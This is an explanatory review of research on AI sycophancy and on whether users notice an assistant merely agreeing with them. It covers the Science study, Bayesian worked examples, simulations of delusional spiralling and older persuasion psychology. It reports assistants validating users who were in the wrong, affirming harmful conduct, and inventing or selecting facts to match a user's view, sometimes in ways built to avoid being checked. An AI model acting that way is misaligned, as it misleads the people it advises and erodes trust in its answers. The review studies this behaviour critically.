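# Whether and why people fail to notice that an AI assistant is simply agreeing with them

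## What it means for an assistant to simply agree, and for a user to notice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a user. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to side with, validate or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and pointed out that most research has examined the assistants and left out the people who use them. The experiments that ask people give conflicting results. In some, people judged an agreeing assistant to be as objective as one that took the other side, and in others they spotted the agreement easily. The results conflict partly because "notice" can mean several different things.

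A man on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people submit their disputes for judgement, described telling his parents and then his siblings at Christmas, in his brother's house, that his wife was six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife had had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, and when she found out about the pregnancy, she spent the rest of Christmas in tears. The top commenter judged that he was in the wrong because he could have told his parents privately at a better time. When asked whether he was in the wrong, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, answered that he was not, that he had handled things "as cautiously as possible" and that he should not feel guilty. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used the case in an experiment. They also had GPT-4o write the opposite reply in the same style, following the commenter's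 argument. Both replies are fluent and draw on facts from the man's account.

To tell whether the agreeable reply was honest, he would need to know how the assistant would have answered someone who gave it the same facts but took the other side, such as a friend of the sister-in-law who thought he had behaved badly. The wording of the reply can't show him this. If the assistant would have reached the same verdict, its agreement did not depend on him; otherwise, it was repeating his own opinion back to him.

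### Agreement that follows the user

An assistant's agreement is sycophantic if it would have given the opposite answer had the user stated the opposite view. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. An honest assistant that believes A answers A whichever answer the user favours, while a sycophantic one answers A to a user who favours A and B to a user who favours B. A user who favours A hears A from both assistants, so they can't tell from that answer alone whether the assistant is sycophantic. Researchers therefore use a paired test, which asks the same question once as a user who favours A and once as a user who favours B.

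The facts have to stay the same across that comparison. If the sister-in-law told the story herself, she would add things her brother-in-law left out, and an assistant would be right to change its verdict if those things warranted it. A user's opinion can also be evidence when the user knows something about the matter. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, describes one proposal that counts as sycophancy only the shift beyond what a perfectly rational reasoner would make after seeing the same evidence. Applying it requires deciding what that reasoner would do, and nobody has a formula for that in a family quarrel.

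Sycophantic agreement is easier to identify on questions with known answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) starts from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly even when the options are reordered. The sycophancy rate is the share of those questions on which at least one wrong opinion from the user changes the model's answer. The screening matters because a model can agree with a user's mistake out of ignorance, in which case it would have given the same wrong answer to anybody.

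An assistant that always agrees with its users will be right whenever they are right, and its replies will then look exactly like good advice. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, label agreement with a true claim "genuine" and agreement with a false one "sycophantic", which suits the arithmetic and simple facts they worked with. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the assistant shifts towards it, and epistemic integrity is lost as a result. For the question of what users notice, the counterfactual definition seems better, because someone who asks for a second opinion and only gets their own view repeated has not received one, even if that view is true.

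Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that models represent the two kinds of agreement differently. They recorded activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, in several open models. In the middle layers of one of them, Qwen3-30B, a simple linear score separated sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly, although the two can look identical in the output, which is all a user sees. Adding the "sycophantic agreement" direction to the activations changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by about one point.

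Flattery is praise or warmth directed at the user, and it can occur with or without sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues give an example of both, in which a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model calls the user brilliant and confirms the answer. The agreement would be just as wrong without the compliment, and a model that gave the compliment but corrected the sum would only be flattering the user. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes whether a model adopts the user's position (agreement) from how favourably it evaluates that position or its author (praise). According to LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, a research group at MIT similarly distinguishes "numerical" sycophancy, which shifts the answer towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which lies in tone and reassurance. Agreement can also come with hardly any praise. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users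 asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

That reply is an instance of social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, usually where there is no factual answer to check against. It does not fit the counterfactual definition neatly. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", the assistant is, strictly speaking, disagreeing with the user, but it is still validating them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that social sycophancy need not involve any change in the model's underlying judgement. Researchers therefore usually measure it by comparing the model's response with what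 people would have said.

### How common it is, and where it comes from

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026) reports that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On requests for personal advice, the human replies that took an explicit stand affirmed the asker's conduct 39% of the time. According to the counts in the study's preprint, the models did so between 77% and 94% of the time, with an average of about 87%. That is 48 points above the humans and more than twice their rate, whereas a relative increase of 49% would put the models at only about 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also describes the published chart in points, with the models 38 to 55 above the human line.

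Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. On a separate set of statements describing potentially harmful conduct, such as lying about when one had sent some documents, the models' affirmation rate was 47%.

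The advice percentages exclude replies that took no explicit stand, which made up 69% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. When all replies are counted, about 12% of the human replies explicitly affirmed the user's conduct, compared with between 11% and 40% of each model's. Cheng and colleagues report that only two of the eleven models fell below the humans on this measure. So an assistant usually doesn't explicitly judge the user's conduct, but when it does, the judgment is nearly always favourable.

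The choice of comparison is also disputed. In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat one another in real life, where they also flatter. Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a source of neutral opinion. They defended their choice of third parties with no stake in the dispute, and added that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results (both the letter and the reply are quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). For the man who asks whether he was in the wrong, a disinterested stranger seems the right standard. For someone who wants comforting, a fair comparison might be the friend of a friend, or a sister.

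The researchers tested these models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has more recent figures from a sample of conversations in March and April 2026. Its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier assessed such things as willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit, so its 9% and the 87% above measure different behaviour and can't be compared to show a trend. The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini is the most sycophantic model on a test of giving way to factual rebuttals and the least on a test of social sycophancy.

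Much of the tendency to agree seems to come from how developers train assistants. Developers collect preference data by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, or by recording ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It scores each answer, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The preference data doesn't record why a rater chose an answer. If a rater picks one because it took their side, the reward model learns to score side-taking more highly, and the assistant learns to do more of it. A rater who noticed the agreement and marked it down would push the other way, so whether people notice matters for training. Of the 106 experts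 whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy.

### Four things that studies call detection

Detection generally means recognising that the assistant agreed because of the user's own view and not on the merits. Studies of detection have measured at least four different things, and the man with the pregnant wife could succeed at some and fail at others.

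Users can easily notice that an assistant agrees with them when it opens its reply by saying so. Agreement is harder to notice when the assistant merely accepts their version of events and goes on to offer tips.

Noticing flattering language means noticing a reply's style. The reply called him "thoughtful", but noticing that would not have told him whether the verdict was sound, because an assistant can include compliments in an honest verdict or write a sycophantic one in dry prose.

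He needs something from outside the reply to judge that the agreement is unwarranted: his own second thoughts about the case, another person's opinion, or the assistant's answer when he asks the same question from the other side. This sense of noticing is the closest to the definition of sycophancy, and users can make errors in both directions. A user who distrusts every agreeable answer will catch all the sycophantic ones but also reject honest agreement, so his suspicion doesn't show that he can tell the two apart.

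It is even harder for a user to recognise the effect on himself. He would have to know how confident he would now feel if the assistant had answered differently, and he did not have that conversation either. An experimenter can estimate the effect by giving different replies to different groups and comparing averages, but no single participant can make that comparison from his own experience.

There is some evidence that people can notice agreement without holding it against the chatbot. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read chats and rate the chatbot on a list of statements. Some statements concerned agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint", where A is the user) and others concerned fawning ("Showed excessive flattery"), and the ratings formed separate but related clusters. Readers who saw more fawning trusted the chatbot less,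 with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two samples, while readers who saw more agreement trusted it neither more nor less. In Stanford's account of the *Science* study, Dan Jurafsky, its senior author, says users know that models flatter but don't know that the flattery makes users more self-centred and dogmatic. Users could also know that models flatter in general and still miss the flattery in the reply they are reading.

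A person may also notice everything in a reply and still not call it sycophantic. Experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues rated 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 to +3. Unwarranted praise of the user scored 1.74, but language that conveys deference scored only 0.21, close to neutral, and individual experts disagreed widely about what counts as sycophantic. If specialists disagree about what the word means, a user's "no" when asked whether a reply was sycophantic is weak evidence that the user noticed nothing.

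### Whom researchers ask, and what they ask

The target is the user the assistant agrees with, and an observer is a third person who reads the same conversation. The 877 people in the studies by Rehani and colleagues were observers who read exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had some participants discuss a real conflict of their own in a live chat, which makes them targets. They asked others to imagine themselves in a stranger's dispute, which puts them somewhere between target and observer. A target knows the quarrel first-hand and would like to be in the right. An observer knows it only from the user's account, but has nothing to gain from the verdict and can watch the assistant take the user's side turn after turn. If observers notice that the assistant is simply agreeing, that is therefore poor evidence that targets would notice too.

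The most common measures of whether users notice are ratings of objectivity or bias, direct questions about sycophancy, and unprompted comments. In the first, users rate how neutral, fair or unbiased the assistant seemed, a quality usually called perceived objectivity, without being prompted to think about flattery. But a user might give a high rating either because they didn't notice the agreement or because they noticed it and thought it was deserved.

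Direct questions, like the statements that Rehani and colleagues used, remove that ambiguity and can be worded to separate agreement from flattery. But they also tell people what to look for. Someone who was content with a chat may look back and find the chatbot "eager to please" only because they were asked whether it was. The MIT group that LaMontagne describes plans to put direct questions to the targets themselves, asking users how far they recognise a model's sycophancy.

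Unprompted comments avoid hinting to participants that the AI may be biased. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write freely about the AI's response, then counted how many described it as objective or unbiased. The researchers call this analysis limited because people leave out much of what they think. A participant could notice bias and not mention it in a few sentences of reflection.

None of these measures captures the effect on the user. To find out whether people recognise that effect, a researcher would have to ask them how much the conversation changed their views and compare their answers with the actual change.

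## How much a conversation can reveal in principle

An honest assistant will sometimes disagree with its user, so a user whose assistant never disagrees has some reason to be suspicious. The more often the user expects to be wrong, the stronger that reason is.

### What five agreements are worth

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an adviser a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions, giving her own opinion each time before the adviser answers. The adviser is either honest, and right 90% of the time, or a yes-man who always agrees with her. At first, she considers the two equally likely.

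Suppose she expects to be right half the time. An honest adviser will agree with her when they are both right (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) or both wrong (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), so the probability of agreement is 0.5. The probability of five agreements in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, with an honest adviser and 1 with a yes-man. Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how probable it made the evidence, puts the probability that she has a yes-man at 1 / (1 + 0.03), or about 97%.

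Now suppose she expects to be right 95% of the time. She will expect an honest adviser to agree with her in (0.95 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 86% of cases. Five agreements in a row then have a probability of 0.86⁵, or 0.47, and her suspicion only reaches 1 / (1 + 0.47), or 68%. She would need 23 agreements in a row to reach 97%.

If she really is right 95% of the time, 68% is the correct conclusion. But a user who is right half the time and thinks she is right 95% of the time will do the same calculation and also get 68%, when the evidence warrants 97%. Overconfidence makes sycophancy harder to notice because someone who expects to be right also expects honest people to agree with her, so she learns little from their agreement.

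The man who asked about his wife's pregnancy had only one answer to judge from. A single agreement would raise his suspicion that the assistant was simply agreeing with him from 50% to 67% if he thought he was as likely to be wrong as right, but only to 54% if he was 95% sure he was right.

Even odds are also a high starting point. A user whose initial suspicion is 1% will be at 24% after five agreements if she expects to be right half the time, but only 2% if she expects to be right 95% of the time. If the idea has never occurred to her, no number of agreements will make her suspicious. This seems to happen in practice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied novices who worked on problems with chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. Many noticed a difference, but in interviews they attributed it to how they had written their prompts and how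 well they knew the subject.

Someone who never considers that an adviser might be a yes-man may still wonder whether it is competent, and its agreement can then mislead her. Suppose she thinks the adviser is either good, meaning right 90% of the time, or guessing. If she expects to be right 95% of the time herself, she will expect a good adviser to agree with her in 86% of cases and a guesser in 50%. Five agreements will then raise her confidence that the adviser is good from 50% to 94%. For a user who expects to be right half the time, the same five agreements are no evidence of competence, because she would expect both kinds of adviser to agree with her equally often.

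People do seem to reason like this. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports two experiments in which participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they already expected. This is sensible with a stranger, as long as one's own expectations are sound.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, worked out the effect of this over a long series of news items when the reader never learns the truth about any of them. Their readers follow Bayes' rule but assume that their own reasoning is unbiased. A small bias can then make them trust a like-minded source more than an accurate neutral one, especially if they are poor judges of the facts. Suppose a reader's own conclusions have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth. Even a perfect source will then have a correlation of only 0.2 with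 her conclusions. An ignorant source that shares her bias, and has a correlation of 0.1 with her conclusions, will therefore look half as accurate as a perfect one. Such readers may also come to overrate their own reasoning, which is what makes a yes-man hard to spot in the worked example.

### Asking from both sides

In a paired test, the user presents each side of a question in a separate conversation. A yes-man will back both sides. An honest adviser who is right 90% of the time will back both only by being right once and wrong once, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the two answers are independent. Starting from even odds, an adviser who backs both sides is therefore a yes-man with probability 1 / (1 + 0.09), or about 92%. If the adviser also backs both sides of a second, unrelated question, the probability rises above 99%. These figures don't depend on how often the user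 expects to be right, so the test works equally well for overconfident users.

The 9% figure assumes that an honest assistant's errors are independent, but a language model that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong again in the same way. An honest assistant that repeats its mistakes would back both sides less than 9% of the time, so seeing an assistant do so would be even stronger evidence that it is simply agreeing. However, honest advisers may treat the user's opinion as evidence, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. If that led them to back both sides 30% of the time, the probability that an assistant that backs both sides is simply agreeing would drop from 92% to 77%.

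Comparing the replies that an assistant gives to users with opposite views can be hard to interpret. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) begins with two real conversations about intermittent fasting. A user who calls its benefits well documented is told that studies have found clear benefits for weight. A user who suspects it is a fad is told that studies find no clear advantage over ordinary calorie restriction. Both replies open with "You're right", and they leave opposite impressions. Yet they don't contradict each other, since fasting could help people lose weight and still be no better than an ordinary diet. Someone who checked each reply for errors might well find none.

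Some users have worked out rough versions of the test on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who caught it giving inconsistent answers to differently framed questions, compared its answers with other sources, or gave it proposals they knew to be flawed. The flawed proposal is an effective test. In the worked example, an honest adviser has only a 10% chance of endorsing a proposal the user knows to be bad, so one endorsement raises her suspicion that the assistant is simply agreeing with her to 91%. A simpler check is to ask the question in neutral terms first, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did with their models, but the user has to think of it before she gives her opinion.

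Few real assistants agree every time, though, and occasional disagreement makes sycophancy much harder to infer. Suppose one assistant automatically sides with the user in 60% of its replies and answers honestly in the rest. A user thinks she is equally likely to have this assistant or an honest one, and then hers agrees with her four times and disagrees once. If she expects to be right half the time, she should now be 72% sure that she has the sycophantic assistant. If she expects to be right 95% of the time, she should be only 31% sure, which is less than the 50% she started with. In that case she expects disagreement to be rare from an honest assistant and even rarer from a sycophantic one, so the one disagreement outweighs the four agreements as evidence.

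### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

The adviser described so far only gives verdicts, but assistants also supply evidence. Evidence chosen to suit the user can mislead even someone who makes no mistakes in reasoning. Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved this for a simple case in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

In this model, a user has seen some initial data and is considering several hypotheses about what produced it. She names one to the chatbot, choosing each hypothesis with the probability she gives it. An unbiased chatbot ignores her guess and shows her a new example from the real process. If it keeps doing so, her beliefs will settle on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead makes up an example from the hypothesis she named. She doesn't know this, so she updates her beliefs as if the example came from the real process.

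The average belief across many such users doesn't change. Before the chat, users give hypothesis h a probability of p(h). After a user sees an example d, her new belief in h is p(d|h) × p(h), divided by the total probability she gave to seeing d, which is the sum of p(d|h′) × p(h′) over all hypotheses h′. The average across users weights each new belief by the share of users who see that d. Users name each hypothesis h′ with probability p(h′), and the chatbot then produces d with probability p(d|h′), so this share equals the same sum. Multiplying by it cancels the divisor and leaves p(d|h) × p(h). Adding this up over every possible example gives p(h), the belief that users started with.

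Individual users' beliefs do change, as a hypothetical example shows. A hundred users each think it 60% likely that a bag holds mostly red marbles (80% red) and 40% likely that it holds mostly blue ones (80% blue). Sixty of them name red and forty name blue, and the chatbot shows each user a marble from the kind of bag they named. Of the sixty, 48 see a red marble, and so do 8 of the forty. These 56 users are now 86% sure that the bag is mostly red, while the 44 who saw a blue marble are only 27% sure. The average across all hundred is still exactly 60%, but it has risen to 74% among those who named red and fallen to 39% among those who named blue. If the chatbot keeps showing marbles this way, about sixty users will become almost certain of red and about forty almost certain of blue, whatever is in the real bag.

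This requires the user to be wrong about where the examples come from, but it doesn't require vanity or wishful thinking. If she knew the chatbot was taking them from her own guess, she would see that they carry no information about the bag and would ignore them.

Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment with 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people might easily guess a narrower one, such as "increases by two".

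The researchers divided participants among five versions of the chatbot. One showed sequences that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 when the guess was "increases by two". Another showed sequences that fitted the rule but contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third took even numbers from a random list prepared in advance, regardless of the guess. A fourth was instructed to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically, with no guidance on sequences, and a fifth was ordinary GPT-5.1, instructed only to run the game.

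Among the 504 people who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule with random sequences, 14.1% with disconfirming ones, 11.8% with the enthusiastic chatbot, 8.4% with confirming sequences and 5.9% with ordinary GPT-5.1. Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with confirming sequences and by 5.4 with ordinary GPT-5.1. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 with random ones.

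Some of the comparisons are weaker than the headline fivefold difference suggests. The researchers predicted that confirming sequences would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Ordinary GPT-5.1 did worse than disconfirming sequences on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), but the two-sided 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. Ordinary GPT-5.1 and the confirming chatbot did not differ significantly in discovery (p = 0.69) or in confidence (p = 0.16). Batista and Griffiths go further and call the two equivalent, but their test for discovery treats any gap under 11.9 percentage points as negligible. That margin is wide when one of the rates is 5.9%, and the 8.2-point gap between ordinary GPT-5.1 and disconfirming sequences would also count as negligible.

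Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of people shown random sequences giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of those shown confirming ones. If a similar share of the random group gave no final rule, and all of them would have failed to find it, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%. So the advantage of random sequences seems solid, as does the effect of confirming sequences on confidence. It remains unclear whether confirming sequences make people less likely to find the rule than disconfirming ones do.

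### Misleading with true facts

Every sequence the confirming chatbot gave in that experiment obeyed the rule, so it never showed a false example. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied how far facts alone can mislead a user. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean becoming dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot.

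Their simulated user is trying to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out giving each answer a 50% chance. In each round she voices an opinion, "safe" or "dangerous", choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The bot then looks at two relevant facts, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. The bot reports one of them, and she updates her belief. An impartial bot picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and invents one if necessary. The sycophancy rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how often the bot behaves sycophantically.

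The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate. They defined a catastrophic spiral as a conversation in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot. When the user took a sycophantic bot to be impartial, spirals were significantly more common even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, and they happened in half of all conversations at a rate of 1. At that rate the bot's reports bore no relation to the facts, so the outcome depended on which opinion the user happened to voice first. A bot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every rate above zero.

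A second version of the sycophantic bot can only report true facts, but it chooses which. It did less damage than the first, but spirals still became more common as the sycophancy rate rose, and the increase was again significant from a rate of 0.1. In the simulation, when the user voices the false opinion, each fact has a 2/5 chance of supporting her, so an impartial bot gives her a supporting fact 40% of the time. A bot that can choose between two facts needs only one of them to support her, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. Most of what she hears then favours the false answer, and she will drift towards it for as long as she keeps voicing it. Checking the facts wouldn't help her, because they are all true.

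### What a forewarned user can work out

Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who has been warned that the bot may be sycophantic and knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports. She doesn't know how often the bot is sycophantic, and begins by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply she revises her beliefs about the question and about the bot together, which makes her as close to an ideal detector of sycophancy as anyone has modelled.

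The warning made spirals much rarer at every sycophancy rate, and on average users learned roughly how sycophantic their bot was. But with the bot that could invent reports, spirals were still more frequent than with an impartial bot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5. They became less common from 0.6 upwards, because such a bot agrees so often that the informed user soon stops believing it. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the rate in actual models at 0.5 to 0.7, a range that includes rates on both sides of that change.

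The informed user remained vulnerable to the bot limited to true facts at every rate from 0.2 up, and was more vulnerable to it than to the bot that invented things. Chandra and colleagues suppose that sycophancy is harder to detect in selected facts than in invented ones, and the numbers support this. Suppose the user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot would give her supporting facts 60% of the time if she were right, and a bot that always picks the most agreeable fact would do so 64% of the time if she were wrong. She would need a very long conversation to tell the two apart. A bot free to invent facts would support her every time, which is much easier to notice.

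The simulated user could separate the two explanations quickly by voicing the opposite opinion, which amounts to a small paired test. An impartial bot in a world where vaccines are dangerous would support "vaccines are safe" 40% of the time, while the selective bot in a world where they are safe would support it 84% of the time. But she voices opinions in proportion to how strongly she believes them, so as she becomes convinced that vaccines are dangerous, she stops saying anything that would expose the bot.

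If the informed user knew for certain that the bot always picked the most agreeable fact, she could correct for it. An agreeable fact would then shift her odds by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.5 for an uninformed user. An unwelcome fact would shift her odds by a factor of 2.25, because the bot reports one only when it has no agreeable fact to report. She is vulnerable because she has to work out the sycophancy rate from the same replies she is using to answer her question.

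Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, an idea from economics in which a prosecutor can design an investigation to raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the design. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the investigation flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, the judge correctly gives each flagged defendant a 50% chance of being guilty and convicts all 60. Knowing how a source slants its evidence keeps people's beliefs correct on average, but some people will still be badly wrong.

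### Where real users depart from the ideal

The simulated users are better at arithmetic than real ones, but they can consult only the chatbot. Batista and Griffiths assume that the user treats the chatbot's examples as a fair sample of the world. Chandra and colleagues drop that assumption for the informed user, but every fact she learns still comes through the bot. A friend or a search engine that didn't know her opinion would give her facts that weren't selected to match it.

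Real people also seem less able to allow for what they aren't shown. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke tested how people form beliefs when a source chooses what to pass on according to its audience's prior opinion. A substantial fraction of participants averaged the information they saw as if nothing were missing, like the user who takes the bot to be impartial. Even people who suspect sycophancy don't always discount what they're told as Bayes' rule requires. Chandra and colleagues cite the chat transcripts of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral.

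Outside sources help only if people use them to check the answers that might be sycophantic. Cheng and Reshidi modelled a company whose assistant is less reliable on the user's topic than the company advertises. The company wants the assistant to look reliable, but gains nothing directly from agreement. On questions that call for an estimate, the assistant does better to exaggerate how far the answer is from what the user expects. Suppose she expects a figure of 100 and the assistant's evidence points to 200. An assistant with excellent evidence might answer 190, while one with poor evidence ought to answer something like 150, so an answer further from 100 suggests better evidence. Exaggeration remains the best policy if she checks every answer or a random selection. But if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the best policy becomes sycophantic for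 at least some answers, because those near her own view are less likely to be checked. A user who checks only the answers that contradict her is therefore checking those least likely to be sycophantic.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary users cope better than these models predict. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, including how to invest money and how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an assistant or went straight to their decision. The assistant was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. After the chat, participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, whereas one might expect them to end up further apart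 if they had taken the assistant's considerations at face value. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the two sides would move further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the assistant to be more sycophantic, so that 77% of its considerations were supportive, the convergence almost disappeared, but the two sides still did not move apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and correct for it. In their model, the assistant shifts its information about the right answer towards the user's leaning by a fixed amount. A user who correctly anticipates the shift can subtract it and recover the information, but one who underestimates it will be pulled back towards her own view. Consistent with this, participants who used AI less than once a week converged less than more frequent users (p = 0.02).

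Another possible explanation for that finding is that the frequent users paid more attention to the conversations, since they also rated them as considerably more useful. Convergence doesn't require discounting, either. Under the model's formula, two users who expect no slant will still move closer together as long as the slant is less than half the distance between their starting points. In the experiment, 38% of the considerations the assistant gave were opposing ones, whereas the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's proof passes on nothing from outside the user's own guess. People can take useful information from a mildly sycophantic assistant without noticing that it favored their view.

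## What research on persuasion and flattery predicts

Psychologists studied flattery, biased news and lying for decades before AI assistants existed. Their results suggest when users will notice that an assistant is simply agreeing with them, although some of the predictions conflict.

### Why agreement looks neutral

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and one that they don't. The researchers varied which research method went with which conclusion, so that neither side's study was better on average. Both groups rated the study that agreed with them higher. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated its quality at 1.5 and the other study's at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −0.3 and −2.1. Guess and Coppock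 repeated the experiment online with 118 people in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) and found gaps of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents.

The students in the 1979 experiment also reported that the mixed evidence had pushed them further towards their own side, but this finding is much weaker. Guess and Coppock point out that the experiment had no control group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a follow-up from 1996, found that genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that it can arise even when people evaluate evidence without bias.

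But the prediction about assistants depends only on the difference in ratings, which Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found to be substantial. People can change their minds because of evidence they rate as poor. A user might likewise learn something from an assistant that disagreed with her and still rate it lower because she thought it was biased.

The difference seems to come from how hard people look for faults. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker. Peter Ditto and David Lopez found something similar with medical news in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Their participants put saliva on a paper strip, a supposed enzyme test that could never change colour. Some believed that an unchanged strip meant they were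 healthy, and others that it meant a deficiency linked to disease of the pancreas. Those who got the bad news waited longer before accepting the result, were more likely to repeat the test and thought it less accurate.

If the man who announced his wife's pregnancy at Christmas reads in GPT-4o's reply that he did nothing wrong, he will probably not question it. If he had read that he was at fault, he might have asked again, added details in his favour or looked for a mistake. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, this tendency to check unwelcome answers more than welcome ones can make sycophancy the best policy for a company.

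Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, describe a more general idea called naive realism, the tendency to assume that we see things as they are and that other open-minded people will agree. When somebody disagrees, people look for an explanation and usually decide that the other person is biased. They see no need to explain agreement, so a user who thinks this way won't conclude that an assistant agreed with her because it was biased. She assumes that any fair judge would have said the same thing.

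### The hostile media effect

Studies of sycophancy often ask people to rate how biased a source is, and research on news coverage comes closest to that measure. In 1982, Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps and Israel's responsibility for it. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the same broadcasts favoured the other side. On a scale from 1 (biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (biased in its favour), pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9, pro-Arab students 6.7 and neutral students 3.8.

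The two groups also remembered the broadcasts differently. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students reported only 16%. But the groups still disagreed about fairness after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for what each student thought the broadcasts contained. Someone who believes the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side will consider an even-handed report unfair, even if she remembers it perfectly.

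An honest assistant may face the same difficulty. If a user is convinced that her sister behaved badly, a reply that gives both sides will seem to her to favor the sister, and the assistant would have to favor the user to seem fair to her.

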